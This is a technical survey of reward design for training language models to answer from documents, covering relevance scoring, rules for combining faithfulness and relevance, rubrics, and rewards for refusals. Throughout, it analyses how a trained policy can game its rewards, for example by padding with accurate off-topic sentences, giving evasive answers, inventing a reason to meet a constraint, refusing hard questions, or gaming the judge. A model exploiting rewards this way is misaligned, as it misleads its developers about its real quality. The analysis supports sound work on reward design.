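Liu and Wang took this prompt from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, who use it openly as a comparison. Their judge is the base model, from which training began:

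R_rel = 1 if the judge prefers the policy's answer to its own, and 0 otherwise

They added this term because a policy can otherwise earn reward with accurate facts about a neighboring subject.

The prompt asks the judge which answer "better follows the user's instructions and provides a higher-quality answer". It also tells the judge not to verify facts or let length influence the verdict. The judge chooses and explains its own criteria, which can include relevance, but also clarity, organization and depth. If both answers name the lost customer and the strike but the judge's answer is better organized, the policy gets a reward of 0 for a fully relevant answer.

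A poor answer can also win if the judge's own answer is worse. The prompt gives the judge only the question and the policy's answer, which suits questions that a model answers from memory. If a developer used the same prompt for the annual report, the judge would have to explain the fall in revenue without seeing the report. It might write a vague paragraph about market conditions, and a vague answer from the policy could then beat it.

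Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the comparison as a guardrail, to track whether training makes the policy less helpful than the base model. The reward suits this aim, which is broader than relevance. At first, the comparison also avoids constant labels, because a policy close to the base model should win about half the time. They sample four answers per prompt. If the verdicts are independent and the policy wins half its comparisons, all four verdicts will be the same in about 13% of groups. If it later wins 95% of them, that share will rise to about 81%, and the relevance reward will rarely affect training.

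### Generating the question from the answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, work backward from the answer. Their system gives a language model the answer without the question and asks it to generate n questions that the answer could fit. An embedding model then turns the original question q and each generated question qᵢ into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity between the original and the generated questions:

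AR = (1/n) · Σᵢ sim(q, qᵢ)

The metric takes the question and the answer and outputs a number that can range from −1 to 1, according to *ragR* (2026), a package that still uses it. The score is meant to ignore factual accuracy and to penalize incomplete or redundant answers.

The table shows how it might work for the question "Why did the company's revenue fall last year?" The generated questions and similarities are made up.

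| Answer | Generated question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| It lost a large customer, and a strike closed one plant. | Why did the company have a bad year? | 0.90 |
| The pension fund earned 4% and remains fully funded. | How did the pension fund perform? | 0.75 |
| The company's revenue fell last year because of events that reduced its sales. | Why did the company's revenue fall last year? | 1.00 |

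The last answer gets the highest score because it repeats the question. It contains almost no information, but the generator can recover the question from it perfectly.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example of such an answer. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, the paper's model, GopherCite, answered, "Because strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside." The page it quoted contains the same claim, so a faithfulness checker would probably accept the answer. Human raters marked it as supported by the quote but not as a plausible reply.

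Es and colleagues tested the metric on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote an ordinary answer and a deliberately incomplete one, and human annotators chose the more relevant answer. The metric agreed with the annotators 78% of the time, compared with 95% for the faithfulness metric on its own test. Es and colleagues attribute the lower figure largely to subtle differences between the answers. The test included no off-topic answers or answers that restated the question, so it doesn't show how the metric handles them.

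Direct judgments by ChatGPT did worse. It agreed with the annotators 52% of the time when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% of the time when it chose between the two answers. Guessing would give 50%. Es and colleagues note that the order of the answers can influence such choices, which is also a concern for pairwise rewards. Current judges are much stronger than the 2023 version of ChatGPT, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare today. *ARES* (2023) trains a separate classifier for answer relevance, and its evaluations were on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than those of Ragas.

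Ragas was designed for evaluation. If it were used as a reward, it would rarely give every answer in a group the same score, but many of the differences would reflect the wording of the generated questions. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so it would amplify those differences whenever the answers were about equally relevant.

### Testing each claim

A relevance reward can also use the same structure as the supported share. A program splits the answer into claims, a judge decides whether each one helps answer the question, and the reward is

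R_rel = (number of claims that address the question) / (number of claims)

If six accurate sentences about the pension fund are added to the earlier four-sentence answer about revenue, and each sentence is one claim, the supported share is 0.9 but the relevant share is only 0.4. Deleting the pension sentences raises the relevant share to 1 and lowers the supported share to 0.75, because the invented competitor is then one of four claims instead of one of ten. This grader can individually identify the pension sentences as filler claims, meaning supported claims that do not address the question.

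The relevant share does not measure completeness. An answer containing only "The company lost a large customer" scores 1, although it omits the strike. The judge may also label a claim relevant when it only restates the question. Some claims are relevant only in combination, so the judge needs to see the whole answer when it labels each claim. For example, "The plant makes most of the company's engines" seems irrelevant without the next sentence, about a strike closing the plant.

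### Two earlier designs

GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a verbatim quote from a web page, already used separate labels for support and relevance. Raters marked an answer as "plausible" if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and as "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An off-topic or incoherent answer was not plausible.

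Menick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer in each pair raters preferred. The model also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible, with the two labels combined into one. The policy therefore received a single score that did not show which quality an answer lacked.

This may have made answers somewhat less relevant. On questions that called for an explanation, Menick and colleagues sampled several answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, raters found a smaller share of the chosen ones plausible.

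*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate reward model for relevance. Annotators read answers based on supplied passages and marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts separately from factual errors and missing information. The relevance model takes the question and answer as input, but not the passages. It splits the answer into segments at sentence ends, commas and semicolons, and gives each segment −1 if it detects one of these relevance problems and +1 if it doesn't.

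Unlike standard GRPO, this training method applies each reward at the end of its segment, so the policy can learn which part of the answer was irrelevant. The method also adds up the segment rewards instead of averaging them, so an answer can get a higher total reward by including more segments that the model accepts.

Removing the relevance model from training made the answers 76% longer, and they copied heavily from the passages. The share of segments that the relevance model accepted fell from 52% to 25%. Giving the relevance model more weight had the opposite effect, as the table shows. The reward models themselves produced these scores.

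| Weight of the relevance reward | Segments accepted as relevant | Sentences accepted as factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |

Answers were about a third shorter with the highest weight than with the lowest. Wu, Hu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward encourages the policy to answer directly and draw less on the passages, which makes answers less complete and less factually accurate. They inspected 30 examples by hand, and 24 followed this pattern.

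Their results also show why a reward for general quality is a poor substitute for a relevance reward. A second policy, trained on annotators' overall preferences between answers, made fewer factual errors than the supervised model it started from, but more errors of irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The reward model for overall preferences picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9%. These models were small by current standards, but the difficulty of judging several qualities at once also applies to the comparison used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

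### Where relevance is hard to define

The relevance model of Wu, Hu and colleagues agreed with the human labels on 69.6% of segments. All 20 of the mistakes they examined involved background information, which the model sometimes rejected when people had accepted it and sometimes accepted when people had rejected it. The model rarely rejected a direct answer. Background can also be essential, because many of the questions were ambiguous and ChatGPT's concise answers often lacked the information needed to clarify them. A grading prompt should therefore state how much background the user wants.

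A relevance reward can penalize an answer for correcting a false premise. Suppose the user asks why revenue fell, but the annual report shows that it rose. The best answer points this out, but a judge without the report cannot distinguish this correction from an evasion. Ragas might generate the question "Did revenue rise last year?" from the answer, which would lower the similarity to the user's question.

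When asked whether websites on the anonymity network Tor get free domains, GopherCite answered "No" and added that they use "pseudo-domain names ending in .onion". Raters marked the reply as supported but not plausible. That rating is debatable, because the reply answers the question and corrects the assumption that these sites have ordinary domain names. The raters did not object to corrections in general, since they accepted another reply that began with "No" when the question was whether microwave ovens destroy most of the nutrients in food.

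When a request has several parts, the share of relevant claims does not show whether the answer covers all of them. GopherCite, for example, was asked what Bayes' theorem is and why it is useful. It answered both parts, and raters found the reply plausible. If it had given only the definition, the share of relevant claims would still have been 1. A judge giving a yes-or-no verdict would have had to decide whether half an answer was enough.

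Human raters can be lenient about this too. Another question was whether it is possible to create and visualize four-dimensional objects, and why or why not. GopherCite answered "No", adding that we cannot directly observe anything outside three-dimensional space and that proving that a fourth dimension exists is problematic. Raters accepted this answer, although it does not directly explain why such objects could not be created. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by giving the judge a separate criterion for each part of the request, each with its own credit w. An answer that covers one of two equally weighted parts then gets half the reward.

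### Other meanings of "relevance reward"

Some papers use "relevance reward" for something other than the relevance of the answer. *Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure whether the policy selected the right passages. The reward is 1 if the selected passages exactly match those that annotators marked as necessary, 0.5 if only some of them match, and 0 if none do. A response that selects the right passages can therefore receive 1 even if its answer is off topic.

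The relevance score can also fall while the answers improve. In one run, Ren and colleagues removed a bonus for outputs that were perfect on format, accuracy and passage selection. The relevance score fell from 86.2% at an early checkpoint to 13.6% at the end of training, while the share of exactly correct answers rose from 58.4% to 60.4%.

Ragas includes a similar measure called context relevance, the share of sentences in the retrieved text that are needed to answer the question. It evaluates the search system and does not depend on the answer. Relevance can also refer to reasoning, as when Nie and colleagues counted only the reasoning steps most relevant to the final answer. A step can be relevant in this sense even if the final answer does not address the user's question.

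## Combining faithfulness, relevance and other requirements in one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each answer, so a developer who scores faithfulness and relevance separately has to combine the scores. The rule for combining them determines whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The rule also has to account for the instruction's other requirements, such as a word limit or a specific format.

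The four answers about the fall in revenue show how much the rule for combining scores matters. A, the detailed explanation with one unsupported figure, has a supported share of 0.9. B, the pension summary, has a share of 1. C, the short explanation with an invented competitor, has 0.67, and D, the remark that the company faced challenges, has 1. Suppose a judge gives A and C a relevance score of 1, and B and D a score of 0. The table shows each answer's reward under six rules and which answers GRPO reinforces under each rule.

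| Rule | A | B | C | D | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness + 0.1 × relevance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | A, B, D |
| Faithfulness + relevance | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 | A, C |
| Faithfulness, with a relevance gate | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | A, C |
| The same, with a second gate at 0.8 faithfulness | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Faithfulness, plus relevance if faithfulness is at least 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | A |
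| 1 if relevant and fully supported, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum adds the faithfulness score F to the relevance score Q multiplied by a weight w:

r = F + w · Q

With w = 0.1, A, B and D each get 1.0, and only C falls below the average. Training then discourages the invented competitor, but it reinforces the pension summary and the empty answer as strongly as the explanation.

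An off-topic answer with scores F₁ and Q₁ beats a relevant answer with scores F₂ and Q₂ when

F₁ − F₂ > w · (Q₂ − Q₁)

If the judge gives only 0 or 1, the off-topic answer gets the higher reward whenever its faithfulness score exceeds the relevant answer's by more than w. At w = 0.1, a fully supported off-topic answer beats every relevant answer with less than 90% of its sentences supported. At w = 1, it can at best tie, and only with a relevant answer that has no supported sentences.

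GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so it reinforces off-topic answers more easily when few answers in the group are relevant. If p is the share of relevant answers and w is the relevance weight, an off-topic answer is above average when its faithfulness exceeds the group's mean faithfulness by more than w · p. Suppose one answer in eight is relevant and mean faithfulness is 0.8. GRPO will then reinforce a fully supported off-topic answer at any weight below 1.6. A relevance weight that works on easy questions can therefore fail on questions where the policy rarely gives relevant answers.

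Raising the weight can also reinforce false claims. At w = 1, C gets 1.67, well above the average, so training reinforces its invented cause along with the real ones.

Weights are also less reliable than the formula suggests. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. The weights must then differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty, and even that does not always work.

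### Products and gates

If the scores are multiplied, an answer with a relevance score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however high its other scores are. When relevance is a yes-or-no label, multiplying by it is the same as using a gate, which sets the reward to 0 if the answer fails the relevance check. B and D then get 0, and training discourages both. C gets 0.67, which is above the group's average of 0.39, so training still reinforces it despite its unsupported sentence.

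The gate and the equally weighted sum give these four answers identical advantages because each answer has a perfect score on at least one of the two qualities, which makes the product exactly 1 less than the sum. The two rules differ when an off-topic answer also contains errors. The sum gives 0.5 to a half-supported pension summary and 1 to a fully supported one, so the policy can still learn to be accurate about the wrong subject. The gate gives both 0. However, if every answer in a group fails the gate, the policy learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO.

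A graded relevance score makes the product less abrupt. If the judge gave D 0.3 for naming the right company and year, D's reward would be 0.3. The benefit of improving one score then depends on the other. Raising faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the reward if the answer is fully relevant, but only 0.03 if its relevance is 0.3. Products also shrink as the number of criteria grows. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, although their average is 0.8.

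If a second gate requires at least 80% of an answer's sentences to be supported, only A earns a reward. But C could still reach 80% by adding two accurate sentences on any subject.

### The eligibility gate in FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models that answer from documents. Its benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Judges first decide whether a response adequately addresses the request. If it does not, it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

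Jacovi and colleagues introduced the gate because a model could otherwise get a high score with short, evasive responses. One of their examples is almost identical to answer D. The request is to summarize the main reasons for a fall in third-quarter revenue, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each response. A response is ineligible only if all three reject it. Each judge then marks a response as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it. The final score averages the three judges' shares of accurate responses.

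The gate lowered the average scores of nine models by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, falling from 85.8% to 82.9% and from first place to second. These small differences suggest that evasive answers were uncommon among models that had not been trained to maximize this score. Training a policy to maximize it pushes the policy much more strongly toward responses that only one of three judges would accept.

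The scoring rule of the FACTS Grounding benchmark would give a policy little to learn from. It gives all four revenue answers 0, because A and C contain unsupported claims and B and D do not address the request. An evaluator can still tell models apart by averaging such results over hundreds of prompts, but in GRPO a group whose rewards are all 0 produces no update. A developer could keep the eligibility gate and replace the second test with the supported share, as in the third rule in the table.

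*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the benchmark with improved judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score, 74.2%. The suite also has a test on images, in which a response must cover the essential facts that annotators listed and must not contradict those facts, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro met the coverage requirement on 67.7% of questions, the contradiction requirement on 58.8%, and both on 46.9%. GPT-5 met the coverage requirement less often (59.9%) and the contradiction requirement more often (64.7%), and its combined score was similar (44.1%). A developer could not tell from the combined score alone which quality each model needed to improve.

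### A bonus for passing every test

Another option is to keep the weighted sum and add a large bonus for answers that pass every test. Ren and colleagues award up to one point each for the format, the short answer and the selection of passages. An answer with perfect scores on all three gets 10 more points, for a total of 13. An answer that is correct and well formatted but misses a passage earns 2.5.

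Without the bonus, the policy improved its answers slightly, but its selection of passages collapsed, as described earlier. The share of correctly formatted outputs also fell, from 99.4% to 86.0%. The three separate points were evidently not enough to make the policy meet all the requirements at once. With the bonus, all outputs were correctly formatted.

The bonus has an effect only if the policy sometimes produces a perfect answer. None of the four revenue answers qualifies, so the reward would be the plain weighted sum, with the same weaknesses. Suppose a fifth answer is relevant and fully supported, and the developer adds a bonus of 10 to the first rule in the table. The fifth answer gets an advantage of +2.00, A, B and D each get −0.49, and C gets −0.54. Training then strongly favors the perfect answer but barely distinguishes between the others, and it now discourages A.

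Ren and colleagues trained on questions whose answers are a word or a short phrase, which a model can realistically get perfectly right. Long answers would earn the bonus less often, as with the all-or-nothing faithfulness reward.

### Fixed orders and training in stages

A developer can also rank the criteria, compare answers on the first one, and use the next only to break ties. When relevance has priority, A ranks first, C second, and B and D tie for last. When faithfulness has priority, B and D tie for first, followed by A and then C.

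If relevance is a yes-or-no label, a weighted sum with w above 1 produces the relevance-first order. An order is less useful when its first criterion is a fine-grained score, because ties almost never occur. If a checker scored two answers 0.901 and 0.900, the first would win regardless of relevance. Criteria near the top of the order therefore need thresholds.

Liu and colleagues describe a rule that uses a threshold in this way. It pays a lower-priority reward only when a higher-priority one reaches a threshold t:

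r = r₁ + r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and r = r₁ otherwise

A gate would set the whole reward to 0, whereas this rule withholds only the second part. With faithfulness as r₁ and a threshold of 0.8, it produces the fifth row of the table. Only answer A gets an above-average reward, and C gets the lowest. This order suits a product in which an invented claim does more harm than a useless answer. If a developer thinks a useless answer does more harm, they can reverse the two rewards.

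Liu and colleagues recommend making the easy reward depend on the hard one. In their mathematics experiments, which rewarded accuracy and short solutions, this improved the prioritized reward more than a larger weight did. It also made the effects of later weight adjustments more predictable. Relevance is usually the easier reward for a capable model, which suggests making it depend on faithfulness. But a policy can make faithfulness easy by writing very little, so the reward that is harder at the start of training may not stay harder.

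Training in stages avoids having to combine some of the rewards. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* first trains on 13,000 prompts with constraints that a program can check. The next stage uses 10,000 multiple-choice questions about long documents and rewards the policy for choosing the correct option. Some documents come with a misleading statement or a temporary rule that overrides the text, so the policy has to work out which information applies. Neither stage uses a faithfulness or relevance judge. The multiple-choice format keeps answers on topic, and a filter is meant to ensure that the correct option depends on the document.

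In this approach, the second-stage reward no longer measures what the policy learned in the first stage, so the policy may lose some of it. This happened in the two-stage tuning experiments of Wu, Zhang and colleagues. Mixing the data helped there, so a developer could keep some first-stage prompts and their rewards in the second stage.

### Learning the combination from pairs of answers

A reward model can learn a combination from examples, so the developer does not have to write a formula. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025), in *RAGferee*, train models to score answers to questions with retrieved documents. They start from a public collection of search queries and have several open models answer a balanced selection of 50,000. DeepSeek-V3 then labels each answer on three qualities:

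- eligibility, which is whether the answer addresses the question;
- factuality, which they judge against the retrieved text, so it corresponds to faithfulness here;
- deflection, which is whether the answer correctly declines when the documents lack the information.

The labels determine which answers form a pair. If the documents contain an answer, the preferred response is both eligible and faithful, and the rejected one is ineligible or unfaithful. If the documents don't contain an answer, the preferred response declines and the rejected one tries to answer. Of the 5,000 pairs this produced, 4,000 were used for training and 10% concerned unanswerable questions.

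The reward model reads the question, the documents and one answer, and outputs a single score s. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

where σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher.

In these pairs, the preferred answer to an answerable question is always both relevant and faithful, so no pair compares an off-topic but faithful answer with a relevant but unfaithful one. The model learns that B and C are both worse than a relevant, fully supported answer, but the labels don't determine which of the two is worse. GRPO would still need the model to score both when they appear in the same group.

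Coman and colleagues evaluated their models on ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of responses. They list its criteria as refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, in that order. Refusal covers both declining when the context lacks the answer and answering when it contains one. If a developer applied the criteria strictly in this order, completeness would matter only among equally faithful answers, and conciseness only among equally complete ones.

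The largest RAGferee model, with 24 billion parameters, chose the better response in 75.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best general-purpose reward model of the same type scored 59.7%, although it had 27 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs. Almost half of this lead comes from questions that the context cannot answer, where the general model strongly preferred responses that tried to answer anyway. On faithfulness in question answering, RAGferee scored 87.2% and the general model 76.8%. They differed little on completeness.

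Access to the documents explains much of the result. When Coman and colleagues trained the same model without the documents or the faithfulness label, its score fell to 56.9%. On another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, their 24-billion-parameter model scored 61.5%, while the same general model scored 74.1%. They argue that this benchmark mostly measures general preferences, since the general model lost only about 4 points when they removed the documents. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments or train a policy with their reward models, so it is still unknown whether the learned combination works as a reward.

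### Constraints that a program can check

Instructions often contain requirements that have nothing to do with evidence, such as "answer in three bullet points" or "use fewer than 100 words". A short program can check these exactly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, add up to six such constraints to each training prompt and compute the reward as

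r = Σᵢ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ

where vᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training and 58 others for a benchmark called IFBench, so that the test would measure more than familiarity with the training constraints.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, an older benchmark whose constraints were part of the training. Leading models of the time scored below 50% on IFBench, but *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports 80.6% for a 35-billion-parameter model.

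The gains came with a loss of general quality. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary chat responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its results in mathematics and general knowledge changed much less. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a usable recipe but break the constraint. The models they trained tend to satisfy the constraint but write a worse recipe. They call this over-optimization and suggest adding a reward model for general preferences.

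A constraint can also conflict with faithfulness. Suppose the user asks for exactly three reasons for the fall in revenue, but the annual report gives only two. Answer C meets the constraint with an invented reason, the competitor. An answer with only the two supported reasons has a supported share of 1 but fails the constraint. Both answers are relevant, so C gets the higher weighted sum if the constraint's weight is greater than 0.33. A developer can prevent this by giving the constraint reward only when the faithfulness score is high enough, or by leaving out constraints that cannot be met from the context.

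Some constraints, such as a formal tone, require a judge. *VerIF* (2025) combines checks in code with a prompted judge. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval with both, 76.2% without the code and 74.7% without the judge. On another benchmark, CFBench, removing the code made little difference (72% to 73%), but removing the judge lowered the score to 59%. How well one kind of grader can replace the other therefore depends on the kind of instruction.

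### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight. It can include faithfulness, relevance, completeness and the instruction's constraints. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

r = (1/W) · Σⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the number of points a judge awards for criterion j, from 0 up to its weight wⱼ, and W is the sum of the weights. The reward is therefore always between 0 and 1.

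A rubric for the revenue question might give 4 points for naming the lost customer, 3 for naming the strike, up to 2 for the supported share and 1 for keeping to one paragraph. If all four answers are one paragraph long, A gets 0.98, C gets 0.93, and B and D get 0.30 each. Specific criteria make relevance easier to judge and measure completeness, so a faithful answer that mentioned only the strike would get 0.60. But the rubric is still a weighted sum, so C loses less than a tenth of its reward for the invented competitor.

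Splitting the judgment into criteria also averages out some of the judge's mistakes. If the errors on each criterion are independent and equally large, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the total falls by a factor of

W² / Σⱼ wⱼ²

If errors in the criterion scores are independent and have equal variance, averaging four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reduces the error variance by a factor of 3.3, compared with 4 for equal weights. The reduction is small when one criterion has most of the weight. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect every criterion in the same way, for example when a judge scores confident answers too highly.

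Writing a rubric for every question by hand would be slow, so Bhattarai and colleagues generate the rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model first analyzes a document, then writes a question with a matching passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. A final step adds expected terms and other cues for the judge. A large model writes the rubrics once, and a smaller one from the same family grades the answers throughout training.

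The judge receives the passage, but the policy receives only the question. Training therefore teaches the policy to give answers from memory that the passage would support, which is closer to factuality than to faithfulness. A developer could use the same rubrics to train faithfulness by giving the policy the passage too.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model earned 26.1% of the available points on new questions before training, 41.8% after supervised tuning and 71.7% after reinforcement learning. The experiment was run only once, and the same judge scored the answers in training and in this test. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model gamed the judge. Better evidence of a real improvement comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, where accuracy on the main set rose from 25.2% to 33.9%.

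RLR³, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), limits how far a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. It marks each criterion as essential or additional and calculates a weighted sum. It then sets the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Outputs that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages also get 0. If the revenue rubric marked the supported share as essential, a partly unsupported answer could still pass, as long as it scored at least 0.5 on that criterion and fully met every other essential one.

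### How normalization blurs several rewards

If a developer adds several rewards together before GRPO normalizes them, the normalization can erase differences between combinations of rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. The answers' totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. The contrast is clearer in the second case, where one answer passes both tests and the other fails both, but GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases because it divides by the size of the difference between the totals.

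Dr. GRPO restores that particular difference by leaving out the standard deviation. But Liu and colleagues found that with more answers or more rewards, it distinguished only slightly more combinations than GRPO. In a tool-calling experiment, it matched their method on correctness but failed to learn the required format.

Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. For faithfulness and relevance the combined advantage is

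A = w₁ · (F − mean F) / std F + w₂ · (Q − mean Q) / std Q

Normalizing the advantages again across the whole batch of prompts keeps them from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, training occasionally failed.

Separate normalization changes the outcome for the revenue answers. In a plain sum, the influence of each reward depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. The standard deviation is 0.14 for faithfulness and 0.5 for relevance, so relevance has 3.7 times the influence even with equal weights. That is why C does so well under the second rule in the table. Under GDPO with equal weights, and before the batch step, the advantages are:

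| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From faithfulness | +0.06 | +0.80 | −1.65 | +0.80 |
| From relevance | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Combined | +1.06 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.20 |

Only A is reinforced, without any gate or threshold, but this depends on the weights. If the developer gives relevance a weight of 0.1 after normalization, B and D get +0.70 and A gets only +0.16.

GDPO amplifies grader noise in each reward separately. If the rewards are simply added together, chance differences between a checker's scores are too small to matter beside a real difference in relevance, but GDPO gives both the same influence. Rounding the scores, or ignoring a reward whose scores barely differ within the group, would reduce this risk.

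GDPO also cannot resolve a direct conflict between faithfulness and relevance. Suppose two of three answers pass only the faithfulness test and the third passes only the relevance test. Every answer's total reward is 1, so GRPO produces no learning signal. Liu and colleagues present this pattern as one where GDPO still produces a signal, but under their formula, if the weights are equal, the two normalized rewards cancel out completely, so the developer has to decide which quality matters more.

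In their experiments, GDPO outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to 6.3% and kept more of the solutions short. None of these tasks included a reward for faithfulness to a text. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies GDPO to a more closely related task, training a model that searches for documents.

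RLR³ addresses the problem by rescaling each criterion's scores within the group before the weighted sum. Yu and colleagues noticed that some automatic checks give more than 0.9 to answers with one mistake and answers with ten. Their rescaling spreads such scores over a range that depends on a threshold τ. If some answers score below τ and others above it, the rescaled scores span 0 to 1. If all score above τ, the range is 0.5 to 1. If all score below it, the range is 0 to 0.5, so the best answer in a uniformly poor group can't get full credit.

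Whether C earns a reward depends on the threshold τ. Suppose faithfulness and relevance are both essential and each have a weight of 0.5. With τ = 0.5, every faithfulness score is above the threshold, and C's becomes 0.5, which counts as partial credit. C then earns 0.75 and A earns 0.93, so training reinforces both. With τ = 0.8, C's faithfulness becomes 0 and it fails the essential test, so only A earns a reward.

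Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about images and compared RLR³ with a reward for correct final answers. With RLR³, the average score over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, 76.4 to 78.1 and 77.4 to 78.2 for three training sets. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the combination rule, because RLR³ also changes how the graders work and what information they receive, and Yu and colleagues did not test the rule separately.

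## Rewarding a refusal when the context lacks the answer

Sometimes the context lacks the answer because a search returned the wrong pages or the document doesn't cover the subject. The best response is then a refusal that tells the user the answer isn't in the context. Suppose the user asks why a company's revenue fell, but the policy receives only the annual report's chapter on the pension fund. A relevance reward favors a made-up cause because it addresses the question, while a faithfulness reward favors a refusal because it makes no unsupported claims about the company.

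The reward needs a separate term for refusals, because combining the faithfulness and relevance scores does not resolve the conflict. If the refusal gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for relevance, and the made-up cause gets the reverse, an equally weighted sum gives both responses 1 and a relevance gate gives both 0. An accurate summary of the pension chapter has the same two scores as the refusal, so no formula based only on those scores can reward one more than the other.

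Some faithfulness metrics don't give a refusal full credit. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored 20 responses with the faithfulness metric from Ragas. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. The metric counts "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context doesn't state it. Reward models can also mishandle refusals. In the tests by Coman and colleagues, a general-purpose reward model preferred attempts at unanswerable questions over refusals.

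### Refusals on answerable and unanswerable questions

A refusal should earn a high reward if the context lacks the answer and a low one if the context contains it, so grading a refusal requires knowing which case applies. Developers can control this when they build the training data by taking a question with a known supporting passage and removing that passage from the context.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) make 100 questions about criminal law unanswerable by removing the passages that contain the answer. They also remove passages on closely related topics, which might give the answer away. When a question is unanswerable, they prefer a refusal to any attempt. When it is answerable, they rank responses first by whether they attempt an answer, then by faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. An attempt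 therefore ranks above a refusal even if the passages contradict it. A developer who considers a false answer worse than no answer would need a different order.

If the score covers only attempted questions, a policy can improve it by refusing difficult ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested the released version of KnowRL, a model whose training rewarded refusals, on 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the original model. But it refused 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

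Scoring refusals as wrong answers trains a model to stop refusing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else with a version that gives refusals 0. Under the first reward, wrong answers and refusals all score −1, so a group containing only these gives GRPO no differences to learn from. If the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages refusals as strongly as errors. Refusals soon fell to almost zero under this reward. On one benchmark with retrieved documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly. When refusals earned 0, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly.

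### When answering pays

Let c, w and d be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and let p be the chance that the policy's answer is correct. Answering has the higher expected reward when

p · c + (1 − p) · w > d, or equivalently p > (d − w) / (c − w)

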